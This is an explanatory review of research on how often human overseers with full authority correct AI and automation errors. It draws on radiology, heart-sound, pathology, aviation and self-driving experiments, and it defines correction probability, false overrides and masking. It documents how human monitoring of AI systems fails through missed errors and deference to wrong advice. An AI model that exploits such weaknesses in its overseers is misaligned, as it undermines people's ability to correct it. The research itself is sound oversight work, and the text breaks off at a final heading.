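# Human oversight of AI systems: how often experts with full authority correct the system's errors

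## What must an overseer with full authority do to correct an error?

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a working definition of human oversight as the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, usually someone with the authority to influence what the system does or its effects. Hospitals, welfare offices and developers of self-driving cars use such supervision as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. They expect that the system will sometimes be wrong, and that a competent person will notice and be free to correct it. How much protection oversight gives depends on how often that person actually corrects the system's errors.

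*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) describes a French experiment in which four radiologists read archived mammograms of 220 women. They also received a first reading that marked suspicious spots with boxes. This reading came from a commercial AI program for about half the cases and from another radiologist for the rest. The four radiologists could confirm a box, dismiss it or add their own, and no third reader could overrule them. They made 1,760 decisions, counting each breast separately. According to the study's table of outcomes, the first reading was wrong in 446 of these, and the radiologists corrected 213 of those errors (48%). They also changed 68 of the 1,314 correct first readings to wrong ones (about 5%).

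These counts combine AI and human first readers, and the sample included far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so 48% is not an estimate of the correction rate in a clinic. Sossavi and colleagues also warn against reading their correction rates that way. Still, the four specialists could see every image and had full authority over the final reading, and they left more than half of the wrong readings uncorrected.

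Each of these radiologists is an overseer, meaning a person who reviews or monitors an AI system's work and may intervene. Overseers have full authority when they may reject, change or stop any output or action, and their decision takes effect. This excludes overseers who have only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. It also excludes some overseers who are officially allowed to override a system. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Poland's job centres could officially override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), reports that local managers in some places discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser under such an order does not have full authority, and a low override rate in that office is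 poor evidence about what people do when they are free to correct errors.

An overseer with full authority can be either in the loop or on the loop. A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors a system that runs by itself and steps in when needed. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish the two by the person's causal role. No output appears without the person in the loop, whereas the person on the loop can redirect a process that would run anyway. A small design choice can change which position someone holds. If a program waits for a person's approval, that person is in the loop, even if signing off has become routine. If it allows a few seconds for a veto and then proceeds, the person is on the loop.

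If the overseer does nothing, an error goes through when they are on the loop, whereas the process stops when they are in the loop. An overseer in the loop can still let the error through by signing without reading, and the position does nothing to prevent that. Baum and Laux therefore regard the right causal position as typically necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient.

### What authority leaves open

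Sterz and colleagues name four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would avert the harm. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which requires staying attentive. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, which means the overseer must want to reduce the risk.

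Full authority gives an overseer most of the causal power needed to correct an error, but none of the other requirements, such as attention and the intention to review outputs properly. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was responsible for intervening, but she was watching a television show on her phone. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. According to the EDPS, its staff had the theoretical power to override the notices and understood them well enough to do so, but management wanted volume, and many employees passed them on without proper review. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists were equally free to dismiss every box, yet they corrected 63% of the AI's false marks on benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits) and only 21% of those on benign masses.

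The four conditions work well for explaining why oversight failed in a given case. They cannot be used to calculate how often it fails, because "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions have no fixed measure. Sterz and colleagues leave these terms vague on purpose so that the conditions can apply in very different settings, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) model oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. In their worked example, a radiologist detects that an AI output is false, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. In their model, this succeeds only if the relevant information is available, the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly, the overseer is capable of intervening, and a workable intervention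 exists. Authority is one of five components of being capable, along with skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with others.

### Noticing, acting and repairing

For the purpose of counting, it is enough to cut the loop into three steps. The overseer notices the error, that is, comes to believe that this particular output is wrong. The overseer acts on that belief by marking, rejecting, changing or stopping the output. And the overseer repairs it, so that what stands at the end is right. The correction probability, c, is the chance that a wrong output, once reviewed, ends as a right one:

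c = P(notice) × P(act, given notice) × P(repair, given act)

In an invented example, an overseer notices 70% of the errors under review, acts on 80% of those, and correctly repairs 90% of the errors they act on. This gives c = 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504, so about half of the errors remain even though the rate at each step looks fairly high.

If an employer removes every obstacle to acting, so that the same overseer follows up every suspicion, the formula gives a c of 0.63. More authority cannot raise it further, because permission to overrule an error doesn't help a person who has not seen it. An overseer who manages 0.9 at all three steps reaches 0.73. To correct 95% of errors, an overseer equally good at each step would need about 0.98 at every one.

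People with full authority may still fail to act on what they notice. Sterz and colleagues write that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a suspect output pass because they expect to have no good explanation for the override. The EDPS paper describes another reason, the fear that the machine will turn out to have been right.

Repair is easy to overlook because, in a yes-or-no task, rejecting the wrong answer also supplies the right one. An overseer who rejects a wrong "cancer" has thereby said "no cancer". In most other work, an overseer who rejects a bad treatment plan or a faulty piece of code must still find a good one. Repair can be a separate step even in reading mammograms. In one case that Sossavi and colleagues illustrate, the AI had drawn a false box in the right breast and missed a lesion in the left. The radiologist found the lesion, but one who had only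 deleted the box would have acted on a real error and still left the patient with an undetected cancer. A correction rate from a task with two possible answers is therefore likely to overstate how often overseers would correct errors in a task with hundreds.

The three figures have to describe the same errors. Multiplying a noticing rate from one experiment by a repair rate from another gives only a guess, since the errors that people notice may be the ones that are easy to fix. The formula also leaves out accidental corrections, such as when an editor rewrites a paragraph for style and deletes a false claim without noticing it was false.

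### Counting what a reviewer does

Besides c, four quantities describe a system with a human reviewer. AI accuracy, a, is the share of the system's outputs that are right before human review. Coverage, k, is the share of outputs that a human reviews. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer marks as wrong, whether or not a repair follows. Among the reviewed outputs in the invented example, it is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, a little above c. The false override rate, f, is the chance that an overseer who reviews a right output replaces it with a wrong one.

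The false override rate must be reported with the other figures because an overseer can reach a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything. For this reason, *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people distinguish signals from noise. An overseer who intervenes on weaker evidence catches more errors but also overrides more correct outputs.

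The table shows one round of review for 1,000 outputs, using the invented values a = 0.90, k = 0.50, c = 0.50 and f = 0.02.

| | AI output wrong | AI output right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Reviewed by the overseer | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 25 | – | 25 |
| Changed from right to wrong | – | 9 | 9 |
| Right at the end | 25 | 891 | 916 |
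| Wrong at the end | 75 | 9 | 84 |

Accuracy rose from 90% to 91.6%. Of the 84 outputs that are wrong at the end, nobody looked at 50, the overseer looked at 25 and left them wrong, and the overseer made the other 9 wrong by changing them.

### Why overall accuracy conceals the correction rate

Many experiments report how often the human and the AI together end up right. That figure combines all the quantities above, and it can be high almost entirely because a is high. A team that is right 95% of the time may have an AI that is right in 80% of cases and an overseer who corrects three quarters of its errors and introduces none. Or it may have an AI that is right in 95% of cases and an overseer who approves everything unread. In the mammogram experiment, the final decisions were 82.9% accurate, against 74.7% for the first readings, but a reader couldn't tell from those two figures that the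 radiologists had corrected 48% of the errors.

How often people follow an AI's recommendations doesn't show how well they correct its errors either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. Their decisions are 100% accurate if the third they reject are all wrong recommendations, but only 33.3% accurate if the rejected recommendations are all right.

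Researchers who study AI advice have built measures that treat the errors separately. They call the goal appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Overreliance is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. In the usual set-up, a person answers, sees the AI's answer and may then switch. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes when exactly one of the two was right at first: the person keeps a correct answer, gives it up for the AI's wrong one, switches from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, or keeps the wrong one. Relative self-reliance is calculated from the first two outcomes. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of cases in which people kept a correct answer, divided by those cases plus the ones in which they gave a correct answer up.

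Relative self-reliance resembles the correction probability, c, but tends to be higher because it counts wrong advice only when the person already had the right answer, which leaves out errors that the human and the AI share. Suppose an AI is wrong 100 times, and its user would have been right alone in 60 of those cases and keeps the right answer in 45 of the 60. Relative self-reliance is 75%, but the correction probability is 45%, or higher if the user finds the right answer in some of the other 40 cases. Published correction rates can also use different denominators. Sossavi and colleagues report correction rates of 13.6% and 19.1%, but as a share of cases that include those with nothing to correct, so these rates are not comparable with the 48% above.

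The blending can also make the AI look better than it is. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls this masking. In its worked example, where every value is assumed, a system is right 66.7% of the time and a corrector fixes 70% of its errors, so the delivered accuracy is 90%. A manager who sees only the 90% will trust the system with more than it can handle. The model treats catching an error and repairing it as one event. It also assumes the corrector never makes a right output wrong (f = 0 in the terms used above), which the mammogram readings contradict.

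### Complacency and bias

Research on automation has four older terms for ways the machine itself may contribute to a missed correction. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour that the machine did not draw a box around. A commission error is doing something wrong because the machine advised it, such as recalling a healthy woman because the machine drew a box where there was no tumour.

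An experimenter can attribute an uncorrected error to the machine's influence only if they know how the same people, or similar ones, perform the task without it. The radiologists failed to detect 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reading missed and let 201 of its 394 false alarms stand, but they might have misread some of those images even without a first reading.

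## How often did supervisors of conventional automation catch its failures?

Much of the early evidence on missed corrections comes from flight simulator studies in the 1990s. By then, airliner computers calculated routes, monitored the engines and reported faults, and crews supervised work they had once done by hand. These computers are conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. Crews could ignore an alert or act without one.

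### When the machine gives no alert

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, some of which it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were noticing substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and changes in the routine's reliability made no difference.

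The good performance in that last condition suggests that people could find the failures on the display and recognise them without the routine's help. When they had other work to do, they failed at noticing, the first of the three steps in a correction. The experiment tested people at a desktop simulation, so it is weak evidence about professional crews.

It also had no group that worked without automation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick included one in an experiment they published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They had to keep on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press.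 Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those averages work out to 41% and 3%, the figures that Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gives from the published paper. The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but her averages imply 59%.

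The students were not experts, but they had everything they needed to check the aid, and the results of those who worked without it showed that the task was easy. Skitka counted any response as a catch, even pressing the wrong button, so students who missed an event had not noticed that anything had happened. Because both groups faced the same events, she could attribute most of the misses to the aid.

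### When the machine gives a wrong instruction

The aided students did worse when the aid gave wrong instructions. On average they followed 3.92 of the six false instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They probably either did not look at the gauges or looked and believed the aid instead. Either way, the correction failed because they did not notice that the instruction was wrong. But a reminder to look at the gauges would help only the students who had not looked.

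Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with a written scenario. She asked 70 students to imagine they were pilots whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, and each time the text stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Most students followed the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had followed false instructions because they had not checked the gauges.

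That conclusion is plausible, but the scenario supports it only indirectly. The students had both readings in front of them, with percentages attached, and did not have to operate a joystick at the same time. Skitka also points out that the simulator's aid recommended action while the gauges usually implied that people should do nothing, so some people may have preferred to act. In the engine scenario both sources recommended a shutdown, which removed that difference.

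Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias* (1998), tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens. Aviation Today describes simulator trials in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

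The pilots were experts, could check the alert independently, and knew that they should. It is harder to say what went wrong, because Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who recalls other signs of fire may never have looked for them, or may have looked and misread them. Interviews after an incident are therefore poor evidence of whether an overseer checked. The trial also tested only one dramatic alarm, so its near-zero catch rate is not an estimate of how pilots handle false alerts in general.

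Aviation Today also cites a study by other researchers in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. The gap suggests the equipment influenced the decision.

Mosier and colleagues also varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and were less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over their data, and it may mean that careful pilots are also the ones who feel responsible.

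### Adding a second person

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch what the other misses. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. They used the flight simulation from the 1999 experiment, now with four flights, and the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. In each pair, one student steered and pressed the buttons. The other helped monitor the display while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

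The pairs did no better than the individuals. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six false instructions. If two people each missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, only about 10% would be missed by both. But the members of each pair shared a screen and an aid, and both had other work, so they were likely to miss the same events. The participants were also students who had just learned the task. According to Skitka's report to NASA, a companion study with professional pilots found that automation bias was also a problem in two-person crews, but the study did not include pilots flying alone for comparison.

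The crew experiment also tested three kinds of training. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, a second learned that they had to, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.59 false instructions on average, compared with 3.84 in the first group and 3.31 in the second. Neither the order to verify nor the word "Verify" printed beside each instruction had a reliable effect.

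None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed. A likely reason is that a trained person can check a false instruction when it appears, but would have to watch the gauges constantly to catch an event that has no alert.

### Watching the road and still crashing

In most of these experiments, a person who missed a failure may have been looking at something else. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a test by engineers at the carmaker Volvo, in which 76 people supervised a self-driving system on a test track. They followed another car for 30 minutes, and then it moved out of the lane to reveal either a stationary car or a garbage bag ahead. The drivers could brake or steer at any time, but 21 of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

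Some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor the instructions prevented the crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that a driver's engagement depends on understanding the need to act, not just on looking at the threat or holding the wheel. They call the problem an expectation mismatch because these drivers expected the car to deal with the object.

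These drivers were on the loop. They had driving experience, unlike the students in the flight experiments, and could check the car's behaviour by looking through the windscreen. They saw the object but didn't realise in time that the car would not avoid it, which still counts as a failure to notice. An eye-tracking camera can show that a driver is looking at the road, but not whether the driver expects the car to fail.

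The track test also gives little evidence of whether people keep paying attention when they use such a system for longer. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports two studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. In one, 29 volunteers received a Volvo with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist. In both studies, drivers adapted their behaviour so they could do other things. Some learned to silence the attention alerts with a quick movement and then went back to the distraction. The studies measured distraction, not how often drivers caught failures, but they suggest that reminders may hold people's attention less well in everyday use than they did on Volvo's track.

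### How far the results carry over

The table converts the results into the share of failures that people caught.

| Experiment | Supervisors | Machine failures per person or crew | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, 1999 experiment, no alert | Students | 6 in eight flights | 59% |
| Skitka, 1999 experiment, false instruction | Students | 6 in eight flights | 35% |
| Skitka, crew experiment, no alert | Students, alone or in pairs | 6 in four flights | 69% |
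| Skitka, crew experiment, false instruction | Students, alone or in pairs | 6 in four flights | 46% |
| Aviation Today, false engine fire | Professional pilots | 1 false fire alarm | Almost none |
| Victor and colleagues, object in the lane | Drivers | 1 after 30 minutes | 72% |

These figures come from measured human performance, but the tasks were artificial. The students were earning course credit, and missing a gauge would have harmed nobody. Real danger might make people more careful, but it might also make them obey an alarm more readily, as the pilots did when the display indicated a fire.

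The machines in the student experiments also failed far more often than equipment in service does. In the 1999 experiment the aid failed on 12 of every 100 events, and the students knew to expect failures. A supervisor who meets an error every few minutes has frequent reminders to check, so the students' rates may well overstate how often people catch the failures of a reliable machine. The Volvo drivers met only one failure and still had a higher catch rate than the students, but an object in the road is much easier to see than a needle in a red zone. The tasks differ too much for the table to show how the failure rate affects the catch rate.

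The percentages are imprecise because the samples were small. With 21 crashes among 76 drivers, the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate is about 19% to 39%. That rate also combines crashes into the car and the garbage bag, and a driver might reasonably worry less about hitting a bag. The difference between 41% and 3% in the student experiment is too large to attribute to chance, but it came from 80 people at one university. The experiments are much stronger evidence that such misses are common under these conditions than they are for any particular rate.

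### How much checking is enough?

A more basic objection is that researchers often blame supervisors for checking too little without saying how much checking would have been right. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who ran a flight simulation with 120 non-pilots, define automation-induced complacency as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. Under that definition, every missed failure is evidence of complacency, even if the person divided their attention sensibly. To show that someone checked too little, an experimenter would need to know the machine's real error rate, how much attention checking took from other tasks, and how serious a missed failure was.

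In the 1999 experiment, students with the aid made about 83 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and students without it made about 72. On the 12 events where the aid failed, students with it made about 5.6 correct responses and students without it about 11.8. The aid therefore led to about 11 more correct responses on the first group of events and about 6 fewer on the second, and students who had it did better overall (89 against 84 out of 100). If every event mattered equally, relying on the aid was better than having none. It was worse only if a mistake on the events where the aid failed did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on the others.

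This only partly excuses the students, who could have used the aid's announcements and still looked at the gauges. They also did not use the attention they saved to steer better, since the two groups did not differ significantly at staying on the target. On average, they believed the aid failed to announce about 19% of events, when the true figure was 6%. So although they checked the aid too little to catch many of its failures, it is hard to say they had too much faith in it.

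Alberdi (2009) criticises the word "over-reliance" for a similar reason. The word suggests a single cause, but several mechanisms can lead people to err when they use computer support, and misdiagnosing the cause can lead to remedies that don't work. Organisations tend to respond with more training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes. In the crew experiment, for example, the obvious remedy was to instruct crews to verify everything, and this had no reliable effect.

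The pilots' response to the false fire alarm is harder to defend, because they themselves had said that an alert alone did not justify shutting down an engine, and then they shut one down on that basis. However, a pilot under time pressure may give more weight to the danger of ignoring a real fire than a pilot filling in a questionnaire would.

### Later research

*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 68 participants monitored drones in a simulation with the help of a collision warning aid. The aid tended to miss dangers for some participants and to give false alarms for others. Earlier work had indicated that the two kinds of error affect people differently, but had not settled whether this was because one kind is easier to perceive or because it does more damage to trust. The kind of error also mattered in both student experiments,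 where participants caught more of the aid's silent failures than of its false instructions. A single catch rate for a machine that makes both errors would therefore depend on how often it makes each.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the field, concludes that both complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as beginners, and it traces both largely to attention. The student experiments had left open whether experience would solve the problem. The review also concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is compatible with the crew experiment, in which people given the best training followed about a third fewer false instructions but still followed more than two in six.

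## How often do experts overrule AI advice that is wrong?

Professionals who use AI advice usually have a better chance to check it than the students in the flight experiments had. They take part in each decision, consider one case at a time and see the evidence alongside the AI's recommendation.

### Heart sounds with a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested how well people overseeing a diagnostic AI cope when it malfunctions. Forty-eight participants saw an AI recommendation for each of 40 recorded heart sounds and made the final decision on whether the sound was normal or abnormal. The researchers call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were more experienced doctors.

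The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its recommendations by hand so that they got worse over four blocks of ten sounds. The recommendations were right for 90% of the sounds in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so a participant's accuracy there equals the correction probability, c. Accuracy averaged 58% (95% confidence interval about 51% to 66%) and varied widely between participants.

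In a task with two possible answers, someone who ignored the AI and the recording and tossed a coin would correct 50% of the AI's errors. These participants were not guessing. In the first block, they classified 81% of the sounds correctly, which puts their false override rate, f, between about 10% and 21%, depending on how many of them corrected the block's one error, compared with 50% for a coin-tosser. Still, the AI alone would have classified 90% of those sounds correctly, so the participants made the result worse.

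Few of the 48 participants realised that the system was failing. After the experiment, six mentioned that it had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. A person can reject a wrong answer without noticing a trend, so these figures do not measure how often participants caught errors. But someone who does not realise that a system is failing has no reason to report it or switch it off.

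In the last block, the sound and its picture on the screen came from different recordings, which was an extra clue. Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the wrong advice. The blocks also came in the same order for everyone. Few real systems go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a slower or patchier decline would probably be harder to notice.

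### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Half of the participants classified each sound on their own first, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise their answer. Earlier experiments had found that this kind of procedure, known as cognitive forcing, can reduce overreliance, and the researchers expected it to help here. But in the last block, these participants corrected 52% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the recommendation first corrected 65%.

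The trial shows no sign of the expected benefit from answering first, but it is too small to show that answering first does harm. The gap between the two averages is about 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could have produced it. However, the two groups' scores changed differently over the four blocks, and that difference was statistically significant.

Participants in the judge-first group also gave an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, which most of these studies did not record. These unaided answers did not become less accurate over the four blocks, but the final answers did, and once the AI had become unreliable, the final answers were less accurate than the unaided ones. Some participants therefore heard the sound correctly but abandoned the right answer when the AI disagreed, instead of concluding that its recommendation was wrong.

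Deferring to the AI may have been reasonable in any single case. Suppose a physician, working alone, classifies 80% of sounds correctly, believes the AI classifies 96% correctly, and assumes that their errors are independent. In 1,000 sounds, the physician would expect to disagree with the AI 224 times and would expect the AI to be right in 192 of those cases (86%).

The assumptions should have become less convincing as the disagreements increased. The same physician would expect to disagree with the AI about two sounds in every ten, but would have disagreed about eight of the last ten. Participants seem to have doubted themselves rather than the AI. Their confidence in their unaided answers fell sooner than their trust in the system, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively and suspect that the 96% figure encouraged people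 to question their own judgement.

### Mammograms, tumour cells and knees

An older experiment found much lower correction rates. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but they were simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists gave the right category for only 20% of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, compared with 25% for moderately experienced radiologists and 46% for very experienced ones.

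When the suggestion was right, readers in all three groups still chose a wrong category 18% to 20% of the time. Experience more than doubled the correction rate but made almost no difference to this false override rate. The least experienced readers replaced right suggestions with wrong categories about as often as they replaced wrong suggestions with right ones. They may still have been able to tell good suggestions from bad, because BI-RADS has several categories and a reader can reject a wrong one but then choose another wrong one.

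Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, without an unaided baseline. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, has one because the researchers recorded people's answers before and after they saw the AI's verdict. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

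Those drops are far smaller than the gap in the mammogram experiment, but they measure something different. In a yes-or-no task, the correction rate is the share of final answers that are right when the AI is wrong. A drop of 4.8 points therefore means that the correction rate was 4.8 points below the same people's unaided accuracy on those images. The correction rate could still be low if they would have misread many of the images without the AI.

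Pathologists often have to estimate a quantity, and an expert who sees a wrong AI estimate can correct part of the error. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Twenty-five of them were pathologists, and most had over 15 years of experience. They first worked alone and, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI program, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second limit.

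Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it placed the sample on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold. These switches corrected a wrong estimate 29 times and made a correct estimate wrong 38 times.

Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful switches as an automation bias rate of 7%, and cite an earlier review that found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields. The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was on the right side of the line, so the share of the AI's errors that led to a harmful switch is higher. If the AI had been on the wrong side for a quarter of the estimates (an assumed figure), that share would be 27%. This would still leave out the cases where the expert was wrong both times.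 However, no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 67 switches may only reflect day-to-day variation in people's estimates.

The AI still helped on average, reducing the mean error of the experts' estimates from about 14 percentage points to about 12. But the final estimates typically lay about halfway between the expert's original figure and the AI's. A pathologist who would have said 20% and sees an AI estimate of 40% might therefore settle on 30%. The pathologist may well regard this as correcting the AI, even though the change has moved the sample to the wrong side of the cutoff.

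Time pressure did not change the number of harmful switches, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. But it seemed to make them worse, as the average error in those cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 without. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced participants relied less on the AI. This fits the mammogram results, although people who rely less on the AI also use less of its good advice.

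*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability law, cites a crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians looked for ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias, or accepting the AI's wrong advice, accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance. Wrong advice was therefore a major source of error in that study. But the percentage is a share of the clinicians' errors, not the AI's, so it is compatible with almost any correction rate. For example, the clinicians might have made 11 errors, five of them by accepting wrong advice. If the AI had been wrong 50 times, they would have corrected 90% of its errors, but if it had been wrong only six times, they would have corrected 17%.

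### Noticing an error without changing a score

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recorded experts' doubts about an AI's scores separately from their revisions to their own. A final diagnosis alone can't show whether an expert overlooked a problem or suspected one and gave way. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored each on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones that were at least two points off on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

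An expert caught an error by giving it an agreement rating of 1 or 2. A rating of 3, the middle of the scale, counted as a miss. Experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers judged valid, and gave the same low ratings to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, at a rate of 55% for scores four points off and 29% for scores two points off. They also caught more of the scores that were too generous (51%) than of those that were too harsh (40%).

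When AI errors are rare, a false alarm rate of 10% can produce more false alarms than catches. If 5% of an AI's outputs were wrong and experts' catch and false alarm rates stayed the same, they would catch 22 errors in 1,000 outputs and raise 95 false alarms. Fewer than one in five of their objections would concern a real error.

The 44% may be too high for ordinary work, because the researchers excluded planted errors that experts could not verify from the video. One video about cell division placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. The AI correctly pointed this out, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation when they watched the video alone, and one said they did not know enough biology to judge. The experts would probably have had as much trouble checking a false claim about biology from the AI.

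The rate may also be too low. Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, and the experts' unaided scores agreed only moderately with one another. A single researcher decided the reference scores after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. An expert who agreed with a planted score may sometimes have held a defensible view.

After reading the AI's score, the experts changed their own in only 21% of the instances with a planted error and 17% of those where the AI's score was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. But the experts were revising their own earlier scores, so leaving a score unchanged did not mean accepting the AI's error. Only 17% of the revisions made in response to planted errors moved towards the false score, which is about 11 of the 312 instances with a planted error. If the AI's score had stood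 unless an expert objected, and the experts had behaved the same way, 56% of the planted errors would have gone through.

The table puts these results beside those from the heart-sound and mammogram experiments. All three used advice that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

| Task and overseers | Share of advice that was wrong | Wrong advice dealt with | Right advice overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
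| Heart sounds, AI's answer first | 100% (last block) | 65% corrected | No right advice in this block |
| Heart sounds, own answer first | 100% (last block) | 52% corrected | No right advice in this block |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 30% | 20% corrected | 20% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced readers | 30% | 25% corrected | 19% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 30% | 46% corrected | 18% |
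| Teaching videos | 25% | 44% caught | 10% marked as wrong |

An average of these rates would mean little because the heart-sound task had two possible answers, the mammogram task had several, and the teaching experts only had to express disagreement. A safer conclusion is that experts with the final say can leave a third to four fifths of wrong recommendations uncorrected, even when they look at every case and errors are common.

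### Evidence that experts can tell when to overrule

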